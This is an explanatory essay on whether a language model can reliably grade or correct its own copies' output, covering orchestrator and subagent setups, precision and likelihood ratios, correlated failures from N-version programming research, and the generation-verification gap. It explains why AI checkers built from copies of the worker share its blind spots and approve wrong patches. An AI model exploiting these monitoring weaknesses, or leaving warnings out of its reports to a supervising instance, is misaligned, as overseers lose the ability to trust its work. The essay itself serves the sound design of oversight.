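# Can a language model reliably grade or correct the work of its own copies?

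## Copies, checks and how a checker is measured

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Many copies with the same weights can run at once, and developers use this to have a model check its own work. One copy does a task, and another grades or corrects the result. This is cheap and needs no second model.

Suppose a coding assistant has to fix a bug in a large web application. One instance, the orchestrator, divides the job and collects the results. It assigns the repair to another instance, a subagent, which returns a patch (a set of changes to the code) and reports that it found the cause, changed two files, and ran the existing tests, which pass. The orchestrator runs on the same weights as the subagent but did not observe its work. It can merge the patch or send it back. Merging a broken patch would put faulty code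 into the product, and sending back a sound one would waste a round of work. The orchestrator and anyone who relies on it therefore need an estimate of how much more likely the patch is to be correct once a copy of its author has approved it.

A *copy* is another instance of the same model, with the same weights but its own context and random sampling. The *context* is all the text an instance can read when it produces its next output: instructions, earlier messages, files it has opened, and the results of commands. The *worker* is the instance that produces an output, and the *checker* is the instance that grades or corrects that output. In the example, the subagent is the worker and the orchestrator is the checker, though an orchestrator can also start a second subagent to do the checking.

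Such setups are not unusual. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, runs on the main conversation's model unless someone chooses another, so the orchestrator and subagent are copies by default. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that can start subagents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists as a useful pattern a separate subagent that looks for faults in each subagent's output.

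### What copies share and where they differ

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the knowledge and false beliefs that came from training. They also share habits of reasoning, such as which approach they try first and which steps they tend to skip. If the worker misuses a library function because of a gap in its training, the checker has the same gap. Such shared errors are the main reason to doubt that a model can reliably check its copies' work.

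Their contexts, however, can differ a great deal. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the prompt is the only channel from the orchestrator to a subagent, and only the subagent's final message comes back. The orchestrator may therefore have a requirement from the user that it never passed on, and the subagent may have seen a warning that it left out of its report. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes the same isolation in a project where subagents write computer-checkable proofs. Each subagent works from the role, instructions, files and background notes that the orchestrator gives it, which can include a list of statements already known to be false. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends using a subagent as a reviewer because it does not inherit the main conversation's assumptions. Claude Code also offers a "fork",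 a subagent that starts with the entire conversation so far and therefore shares the context as well as the weights.

Random sampling can also make copies differ, because a model picks each next piece of text partly by chance. The effect may be smaller than one would hope. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. Three of the models reviewed the same designs five times each with sampling switched on, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the items.

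Changing the instructions can change the result much more. Mahmud's standard prompt required the verdict before the reason. Under that prompt, Google's Gemma 4 declared one module correct and then explained that it was buggy. Reversing the order and adding an instruction to trace the logic raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 70% to 86%, with the same weights.

One instance may also be able to run code that the other can only read. But a checker can have an advantage even without better tools. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the worker and checker the same model and tools, and they name several advantages the checker still has. It can see several attempts side by side, put all its effort into finding evidence on one doubtful claim, and use checking procedures drawn from earlier failures. The researchers concede that an error from a shared blind spot will remain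 if the checker never examines the claim.

### Verdict, location, repair and choice

"Checking" can mean judging an output, finding the error in it, fixing it, or choosing the best of several outputs. A checker that is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at another, and much of the confusion about self-checking comes from assuming that a result about one task applies to the others.

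A checker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, called 74% of Mahmud's buggy modules buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The strongest reviewers were nearly always right for the right reason. A wrong explanation does no harm if the orchestrator only accepts or rejects work, but if the orchestrator passes it back to the subagent, the subagent will try to fix code that was already correct.

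Locating an error is harder than suspecting one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) isolates this task by giving a model its own reasoning as numbered steps and asking for the number of the first wrong step, or zero if there is none. The task is difficult because a mistaken step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step a checker rejects can come after the actual error (*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, 2026). *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution, since the reference may use different steps. A corrected version of the student's own solution helped markedly.

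A checker can locate an error correctly and still fail to repair it. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked errors in pieces of reasoning and proposed a local fix for each. A second OpenAI model audited 48 of these. It confirmed 42 of the locations and accepted the repairs for 33 of those 42, or about two thirds of all 48. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the auditor was also a language model.

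Choosing among outputs requires only a ranking, and the result can be no better than the best candidate, which may still be bad. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) drew one patch from each of three different models for every task in a standard set of software bugs. The candidates solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, the verifier's picks solved 78.2%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, so the verifier achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Repair can exceed this limit because it can produce an output that was not among the candidates. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check ten of its own attempts at each task, choosing raised the average score from 49.6 to 53.7, and choosing followed by revision raised it to 56.1.

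Most of Mahmud's models were also better at picking the correct one of two modules than at judging each alone, although weaker ones often switched their answer when the order was reversed. The orchestrator has only a single patch and nothing to compare it with, so it has to give a verdict on that patch alone.

### Error rates, precision and verifier gain

A checker can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it approves, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The orchestrator needs to know how many of the approved patches are correct, which neither rate measures. *Precision* is the share of approved outputs that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced *verifier gain*, which measures what the check adds by subtracting the share of all outputs that are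 correct from precision.

Suppose a worker produces 100 outputs and 70 are correct. A lenient checker approves 95% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, so on average it approves 66.5 correct outputs and 18 wrong ones. This makes 78.7% of the approved work correct, 8.7 percentage points more than without the checker. If the checker approved only 20% of the wrong outputs and still approved 95% of the correct ones, an average of six wrong outputs would get through and 91.7% of the approved work would be correct. The table adds a strict checker, which rejects many correct outputs, and one that approves everything.

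| Checker | Approves, of correct outputs | Approves, of wrong outputs | Accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 8.7 |
| Sharper | 95% | 20% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 21.7 |
| Strict | 70% | 5% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 27.0 |

Accuracy here is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it is the figure people most often quote. The strict checker is slightly less accurate than the lenient one, even though its approved work contains 3% errors and the lenient one's contains 21%. But the strict checker approves only about half of what it sees, so the worker has to produce roughly two outputs for each one that passes. Accuracy can also make a poor checker look good when the worker is good. If 95 of the 100 outputs were correct, a checker that approved everything would be 95% accurate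 without catching any errors.

The same thing happens with real models. In Mahmud's test, where half the modules were buggy, GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt was only slightly more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B, at 69.7% against 66.2%. But GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8% of the buggy modules, while Llama accepted 26.3%. So about 96% of the modules GPT-4.1 approved were correct, compared with 69% for Llama.

A little algebra shows what drives the gain. Write *a* for the share of all outputs that are correct, *T* for the share of correct outputs that the checker approves, and *F* for the false acceptance rate. Then:

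precision = *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

verifier gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*T* − *F*) / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The gain is positive exactly when *T* is larger than *F*, meaning the checker is more likely to approve correct work than wrong work. The gain shrinks towards zero as the worker's accuracy nears 100%, because there are few errors left to filter out.

Statisticians call the difference *T* − *F* Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judge models by J, or by balanced accuracy, which carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 of them, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed only 20. Their argument holds for comparing how often different models misbehave, but J weights the two kinds of error equally, which may not suit an orchestrator.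 In the table, the sharper checker has the higher J (0.75 against 0.65), but the strict one has the higher gain. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a bad merge does compared with a wasted round of work.

The study closest to the opening example suggests that the lenient row is realistic. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three levels of effort. Agents had written the patches for Django, a web framework, and all the wrong ones had already passed a benchmark's tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, they accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Every combination accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

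How much a reviewer with those error rates helps depends on the share of patches that are correct before review. In the study's sample, 39% of all patches were correct, compared with 50% of the approved ones. Shen and colleagues count about 83% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests as correct, and review with the same error rates would raise that share to only about 89%. The study's patches came from many different agents, so it shows how well current models review code in general, but it does not isolate how well a model reviews the work of its own copy.

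Model reviewers are lenient in some settings and strict in others. Eleven of Mahmud's twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of buggy modules, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that models often reject correct software, and warns that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. The contrast with the Django results is probably due to the kind of error. Mahmud's buggy modules had failed their tests, whereas the wrong Django patches had passed theirs and were harder to spot. The subagent's patch in the example resembles the Django patches because it also comes with passing tests.

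All these rates depend on labels for which outputs are correct, and those labels are less reliable than the precision of the rates implies. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels and changed 11. For 32 of the 55 patches they still count as wrong, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks for, so some of the "false" acceptances may be defensible. Mahmud discarded six supposedly buggy modules that turned out to work, and those six had accounted for half of the apparent misses.

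Whether a copy's check is "reliable" depends on the standard. The lowest standard is that it be better than no check, which requires only that *T* exceed *F*. Every checker in the table meets it except the one that approves everything, and so do the Claude reviewers taken together. A second standard is that the check be good enough to act on. At 91.7% precision, one approved patch in twelve is wrong, which may be acceptable for a draft that a person will read but would be alarming in code that moves money. Meeting this standard depends on the worker as well as the checker. If the worker is right 95% of the time, the sharper checker's precision rises to 98.9%. A third standard is that the copy be as good as an independent reviewer, either a different model or a person, which can be tested only by comparing them on the same outputs. A copy might meet the second standard but not the third if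 the worker makes few mistakes and its copies cannot detect them.

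## What a copy's approval is worth when errors are shared

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of an approval. It is simplest in terms of odds. If 70 of 100 outputs are correct, the odds that one of them is correct are 70 to 30, or 2.33. After an approval they become:

odds after approval = prior odds × P(approve | correct) / P(approve | wrong)

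This fraction, *T*/*F* in the earlier notation, is the *likelihood ratio* of the approval. The lenient checker in the table above has a ratio of 95% to 60%, or 1.58. Its approval raises the odds from 2.33 to 3.69, which corresponds to the 78.7% precision in the table. The ratio is 4.75 for the sharper checker and 14 for the strict one. The Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested on Django patches have a ratio of 1.56, almost the same as the lenient checker.

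If a checker is as likely to approve a wrong output as a correct one, the ratio is 1 and its approval carries no information. This is true even of a strict checker that approves only 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones.

The ratio for a rejection is (1 − *T*)/(1 − *F*). For the lenient checker this is 5% divided by 40%, or one eighth, so a rejection lowers the chance that the output is correct from 70% to about 23%. An orchestrator should give a lenient checker's rejections much more weight than its approvals.

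Multiplying the ratios from several approvals is valid only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. Two approvals from lenient checkers would then raise the odds to 5.85 to 1, an 85% chance that the work is correct. But if every copy repeats the first one's verdict, the precision stays at 78.7% however many copies approve. The models that Mahmud ran repeatedly on the same designs were much closer to this second case.

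Even a single approval is weaker evidence when the checker's errors are related to the worker's. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical treatment of systems built from several language-model instances, gives a formula for this. Suppose a checker would catch a share *q* of errors if its failings were independent of the worker's, and let *s* be the chance that both share the cause of the failure. The checker then catches only *q*(1 − *s*) of errors. With *q* at 90% and *s* at 50%, it catches 45% of errors and accepts 55%. If it approves 95% of correct work, the likelihood ratio of its approval drops from 9.5 to 1.7. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, since it implies that a checker never catches an error whose cause it shares.

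### Why independent runs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

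They start from a function θ(*x*), the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for a specification that would fail on input *x*. For copies of a language model, one can read θ(*x*) as the chance that a fresh instance fails at task *x*. Two instances that work separately on the same task both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), so for any given task their failures really are independent. But nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is, and the overall rate of double failure is the average of θ² over all tasks:

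P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over tasks and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between tasks. The second equality follows from the definition of variance. Because a variance cannot be negative, double failures are always at least as common as independence would predict, and the two rates are equal only if every task is equally hard.

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on every task. Two copies then both fail on 1% of tasks. Now suppose it fails 82% of the time on a hard tenth of the tasks and 2% of the time on the rest. The average is still 10%, but both copies now fail on 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or 6.76%, of tasks. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the same result as a conditional probability. If θ is the probability of failure on a given task, then once one run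 has failed, the chance that the other fails too is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. In the example this is 67.6%, nearly seven times the average rate. The chance is higher because the first failure is a sign that the task is one of the hard ones, not because it causes the second failure.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less reliable even when each version rarely fails. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where a single software version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven input difficulty they assumed, reaching the same rate would take seventeen versions.

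Adding copies to a majority vote can raise the error rate. On any task where θ is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. In the example with the hard tenth, a single run fails on 10% of tasks and a majority of three on 9.25%, but a majority of five fails on 9.57%. As more copies are added, the rate climbs back toward 10%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hard tenth of tasks and right on the rest.

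Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the analysis to versions that come from different methods. Each method has its own function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same tasks, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose two different models have the same failure rates as before, but the tenth of tasks that is hard for one doesn't overlap with the tenth that is hard for the other. Both models then fail on only 0.36% of tasks, which is less than if their failures were independent. Two copies with the same instructions have the same θ, so their covariance is a variance and cannot be negative. Different contexts could make θ differ between copies, but only to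 the extent that they change which tasks are hard.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic experiment, in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

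About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume programs fail independently overstate the reliability of systems that vote among them, but that voting might still be useful. Their programmers were different people with different educations, so there is even less reason to assume that copies of one model make errors independently.

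### Failing at a task and missing an error in it

All of this describes instances that attempt the same task, whereas a checker reads an existing attempt. It may recognise a mistake it would have made itself, or miss one in a task it could have done correctly. For conventional software, Popov and Strigini's *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010) calls a system asymmetric if one part computes and another detects errors, and calls N-version programming symmetric. A worker and a checker form an asymmetric pair, so θ alone does not determine the checker's false acceptance rate.

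The mathematics still applies if θ stands for the chance of missing an error. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used it this way in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* to study methods of finding faults in a single program. A fault that survives one round of a method is probably one the method is bad at finding, so a second round of the same method finds fewer faults than it would if the rounds were independent. A different method may find more than independence would predict if it is good at finding what the first one misses. Littlewood and colleagues compare this to checking a long calculation, where a colleague's check using a different approach deserves more trust than an exact repetition of one's own working.

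For a worker and a checker, let *w*(*x*) be the chance that the worker fails at task *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the checker approves the result if it is wrong. Provided that the two chances are independent for any given task, the false acceptance rate is:

*F* = E[*m*] + Cov(*w*, *m*) / E[*w*]

Testing with planted errors can make a copy look like a much better checker than it is. Suppose the same worker, with its hard tenth of tasks, is paired with a checker that misses 60% of errors on those tasks and 10% on the others. A test that plants one error in every task would show the checker missing 15% of them. In use, however, 82% of the worker's errors occur on the hard tasks, so the checker would approve 51% of the wrong outputs.

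The covariance can be small. For example, a program may be very hard to write but crash obviously when it is wrong, so a checker could catch most of the errors on the tasks where the worker makes most of them. How strongly *w* and *m* vary together has to be measured, and it will differ from one kind of task to another.

### Slips and systematic errors

Some checkers redo the task and compare answers, which usually exposes random slips but usually misses systematic errors. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in one out of fifty attempts at a calculation. If one run drops the sign, a second will almost certainly keep it, and the answers will differ. A systematic error comes from something that stays the same between runs, such as a false belief stored in the weights, a habit of reasoning or an ambiguous instruction in both contexts, so a second run will usually repeat it.

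Most tasks lie in between, and θ(*x*) measures where. In the example, a second run repeats a failure 2% of the time on an easy task and 82% of the time on a hard one. Only a tenth of the tasks are hard, but they account for 82% of all failures, so resampling usually repeats a failure.

When a question has one right answer, disagreement between runs of a model shows that at least one answer is wrong and that further checking is worthwhile. Agreement is less informative because the runs may all have made the same error, and more runs of the same model cannot settle whether they did. Comparing two wrong answers still reveals a problem if they differ, so the method's reliability depends on how often wrong answers coincide.

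### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used questions from two public leaderboards and covered more than 350 models, most of them from before 2025. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

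The models in each pair were different, but some were closely related. When a Llama model that can also process images and a related text-only Llama model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. In general, wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

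Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the check misses shared errors whatever their cause. When they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges therefore tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company.

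A rough calculation shows how much shared errors can weaken a copy's approval as evidence. Suppose two copies each fail on 10% of problems, with the uneven difficulty described above, and their wrong answers match in 60% of the cases where both fail. If the checker solves the problem again and approves matching answers, it approves 96.4% of correct answers and 40.6% of wrong ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, and 4.5% of the approved answers are wrong. If the failures were independent and the wrong answers matched in a third of double failures, the ratio would be 27 and 0.4% of the approved answers would be wrong.

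In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by the same model tend to fail together. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt, taking five samples for each combination. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on a larger set. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

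Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and compared the gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have produced. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected from independent failures, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. With three programs, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than from more samples of their own. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution, so an orchestrator probably cannot make its copies independent just by rewording their instructions.

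Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. So two copies can give different wrong answers for the same reason, and agreement between their answers can understate how much of their reasoning is shared.

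The study's measure of independence treats the tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the dependence it found comes from uneven difficulty (the Eckhardt–Lee effect). The rest may come from habits specific to a model. Most of the models were small or no longer current, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 24% and 27% figures are evidence that copies fail together more than different models do, but they are not estimates for the strongest models of late 2026.

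More capable coding agents also share faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with agents in place of students. It used the same missile specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 tests. About 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

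Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Programs from different agents and in different languages had this fault. Ron and colleagues traced another group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle, so this shared error came from the input and not from the weights.

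Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for the majority across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests and the worst group on 419, which is exactly the number of tests on which at least two programs failed together in each of the three languages. Voting thus eliminated faults unique to one program, but the common fault remained whenever two of the three programs had it. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so the experiment does not show how repeated runs of one combination would compare.

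Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured verdicts instead of attempts. Nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer for each pair. Kohli summarised the overlap in the judges' errors with a formula from survey statistics, the *effective number of votes*:

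*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*k* is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges always err on the same items. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the *k* correlated votes. With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, *n*_eff is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise *n*_eff above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

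The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Random sampling left the effective number of votes at 2.17, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 because their errors became more alike.

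People also disagree about such sentences, but the judges' shared "errors" don't seem to be just reasonable alternative readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 in a separate test where the judges chose the better of two responses. Neither test involved long outputs or code, where the correlation could be different.

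Kohli's panel consisted of nine different models from seven families, so the 2.18 figure doesn't apply to nine copies of one model. Copies' errors are likely to be more strongly correlated, as the same-model votes in Nogueira and colleagues' study suggest. In the example with the hard tenth, the correlation between two copies' failures is 0.64. With that correlation, nine copies would count as 1.47 independent votes, and no number of copies would count as more than 1.56.

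## When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a copy can check work more reliably than it could by redoing the task. Filling in a Sudoku grid requires searching through many combinations of digits, while checking a finished grid only requires seeing that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. A model that fails at the search may still manage the check and catch an error that it would have made itself.

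Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used a logic puzzle whose solutions are easier to check than to find. The task is to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or e or not f", holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but a single failed clause proves that a proposed solution is wrong. Any exact checker could also find a solution by testing candidates one after another, so the two tasks differ in how much search they require, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a verifier built from a language model can score correct answers above wrong ones even if the model would almost never generate a correct one.

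Checking can also be the harder task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe a question as having a set of correct answers. The worker needs to find only one of them, by whatever method it finds easiest, but the checker must judge whether an answer is in the set even if it came from an unfamiliar method. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models incorrect programs and asked for an input on which each would fail. Even when they could run code, the models found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs. The researchers had excluded programs that random inputs would expose, and the models date from early 2025.

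Checking a fact may be as hard as recalling it. To confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that can't look up the answer has to rely on the same memory it would use to name the capital.

The argument "checking is easier, so self-checking works" therefore needs three premises:

1. The task offers an easier route to a verdict than doing the work again.
2. The checker takes that route and follows it correctly.
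3. The checker's errors on that route do not fall on the same outputs as the worker's errors.

Even when checking is easy, a checker may skip part of it. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24, using each exactly once. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) prints 6 / (1 / 4) as a sample model answer for the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6. This equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s, so a checker that only does the arithmetic will approve it.

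### Measuring the gap

The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in a model's outputs when its own judgments filter or weight them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition. A model *f* produces outputs *y* for a task *x*, and a checker *g* scores each one. A function *w* turns the score into a weight, which changes how much each output counts:

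new probability of *y* ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(score that *g* gives *y*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Let *J* be the average utility of the outputs over all tasks, where a correct output has utility 1 and a wrong one 0. The absolute gap is the utility after reweighting minus the utility before:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

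If *f* and *g* are the same model, this measures what it gains from checking itself. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap. It divides the gain on each task by the largest gain possible there, and then averages over tasks:

relative gap = E[(*U*after(*x*) − *U*before(*x*)) / (*U*max − *U*before(*x*))]

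Suppose a model solves one problem in 40% of its attempts and another in 90%, and filtering raises these rates to 60% and 95%. The absolute gap is the average gain, 12.5 points. The relative gap is the average reduction in the error rate, about 42%, because filtering cut the error rate by a third on the first problem and by half on the second.

With a simple filter, the absolute gap is similar to verifier gain, except that the gap compares each output only with other outputs for the same task. If a checker approves work more often on easy tasks but can't tell right from wrong outputs within any task, its verifier gain is positive but its gap is zero.

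Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not had the extra training that turns such models into assistants. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and scored each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, some of the weakest models, such as Llama 2 7B, had no positive gap with nearly every scoring method, although they could solve some of the problems. When the models justified each score in words, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training, the main phase of a model's training, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation.

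The gap disappeared on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen 2 model answered 41% of them correctly, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than one point and helped the smaller versions no more than that. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and also found that checking helps less on some tasks than on others.

On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen 2 model from 9% to 26%, but it did not help the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer, even though checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one.

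These measurements are dated, since the models wrote short answers and had no training in extended reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers three later models that reason at length: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts graded every step of 200 solutions that these models wrote to olympiad-level problems, and each model then graded its own solutions. Each model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier than producing.

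That comparison sets a low bar, since a checker that approved every step would match the worker's share of correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded that share while calling the vast majority of steps correct.

Longer reasoning improved the checks. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 60 to 71, on a scale that combines accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on wrong ones. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort checks by the same model did not meaningfully improve the score.

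More recent models can still be much better at writing proofs than at checking them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both tasks and gave them expert-graded proofs to check.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs approved | Invalid proofs approved | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
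| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at checking. The proofs being checked came from several models, and Kong and colleagues selected those on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so error rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs. Instructions may also help. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that frontier models check poorly by default but can check accurately when directed to.

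### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia because recalling a fact involves no search that a checker could skip. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that a gap can appear anyway. They distinguish this factual gap from the computational gap in puzzles like Sudoku, and from an aesthetic gap, such as when a reader recognises great prose but can't write it.

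To control what the models had learned, the researchers invented 150 facts, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten rewordings of each fact. During training, they repeatedly tested whether each model could supply the right answer, confirm it, and reject a wrong one. The training text contained only statements, not questions.

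All eight models learned to verify answers before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge a proposed answer well above chance but almost never produce the right one itself. More training usually closed this gap. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model may therefore recognize a fact that it remembers too weakly to recall. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes extreme cases, in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. That ranking drew on knowledge the model encodes but does not express, so a copy that grades in words might not have the same advantage.

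Updating a fact caused a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence, the models began to give the new answer but still confirmed the old one too, which they call a "multi-verse" state. A coding assistant could fail in the same way after a library function changes. It might use the new version in its own code and still approve a patch that relies on the old one.

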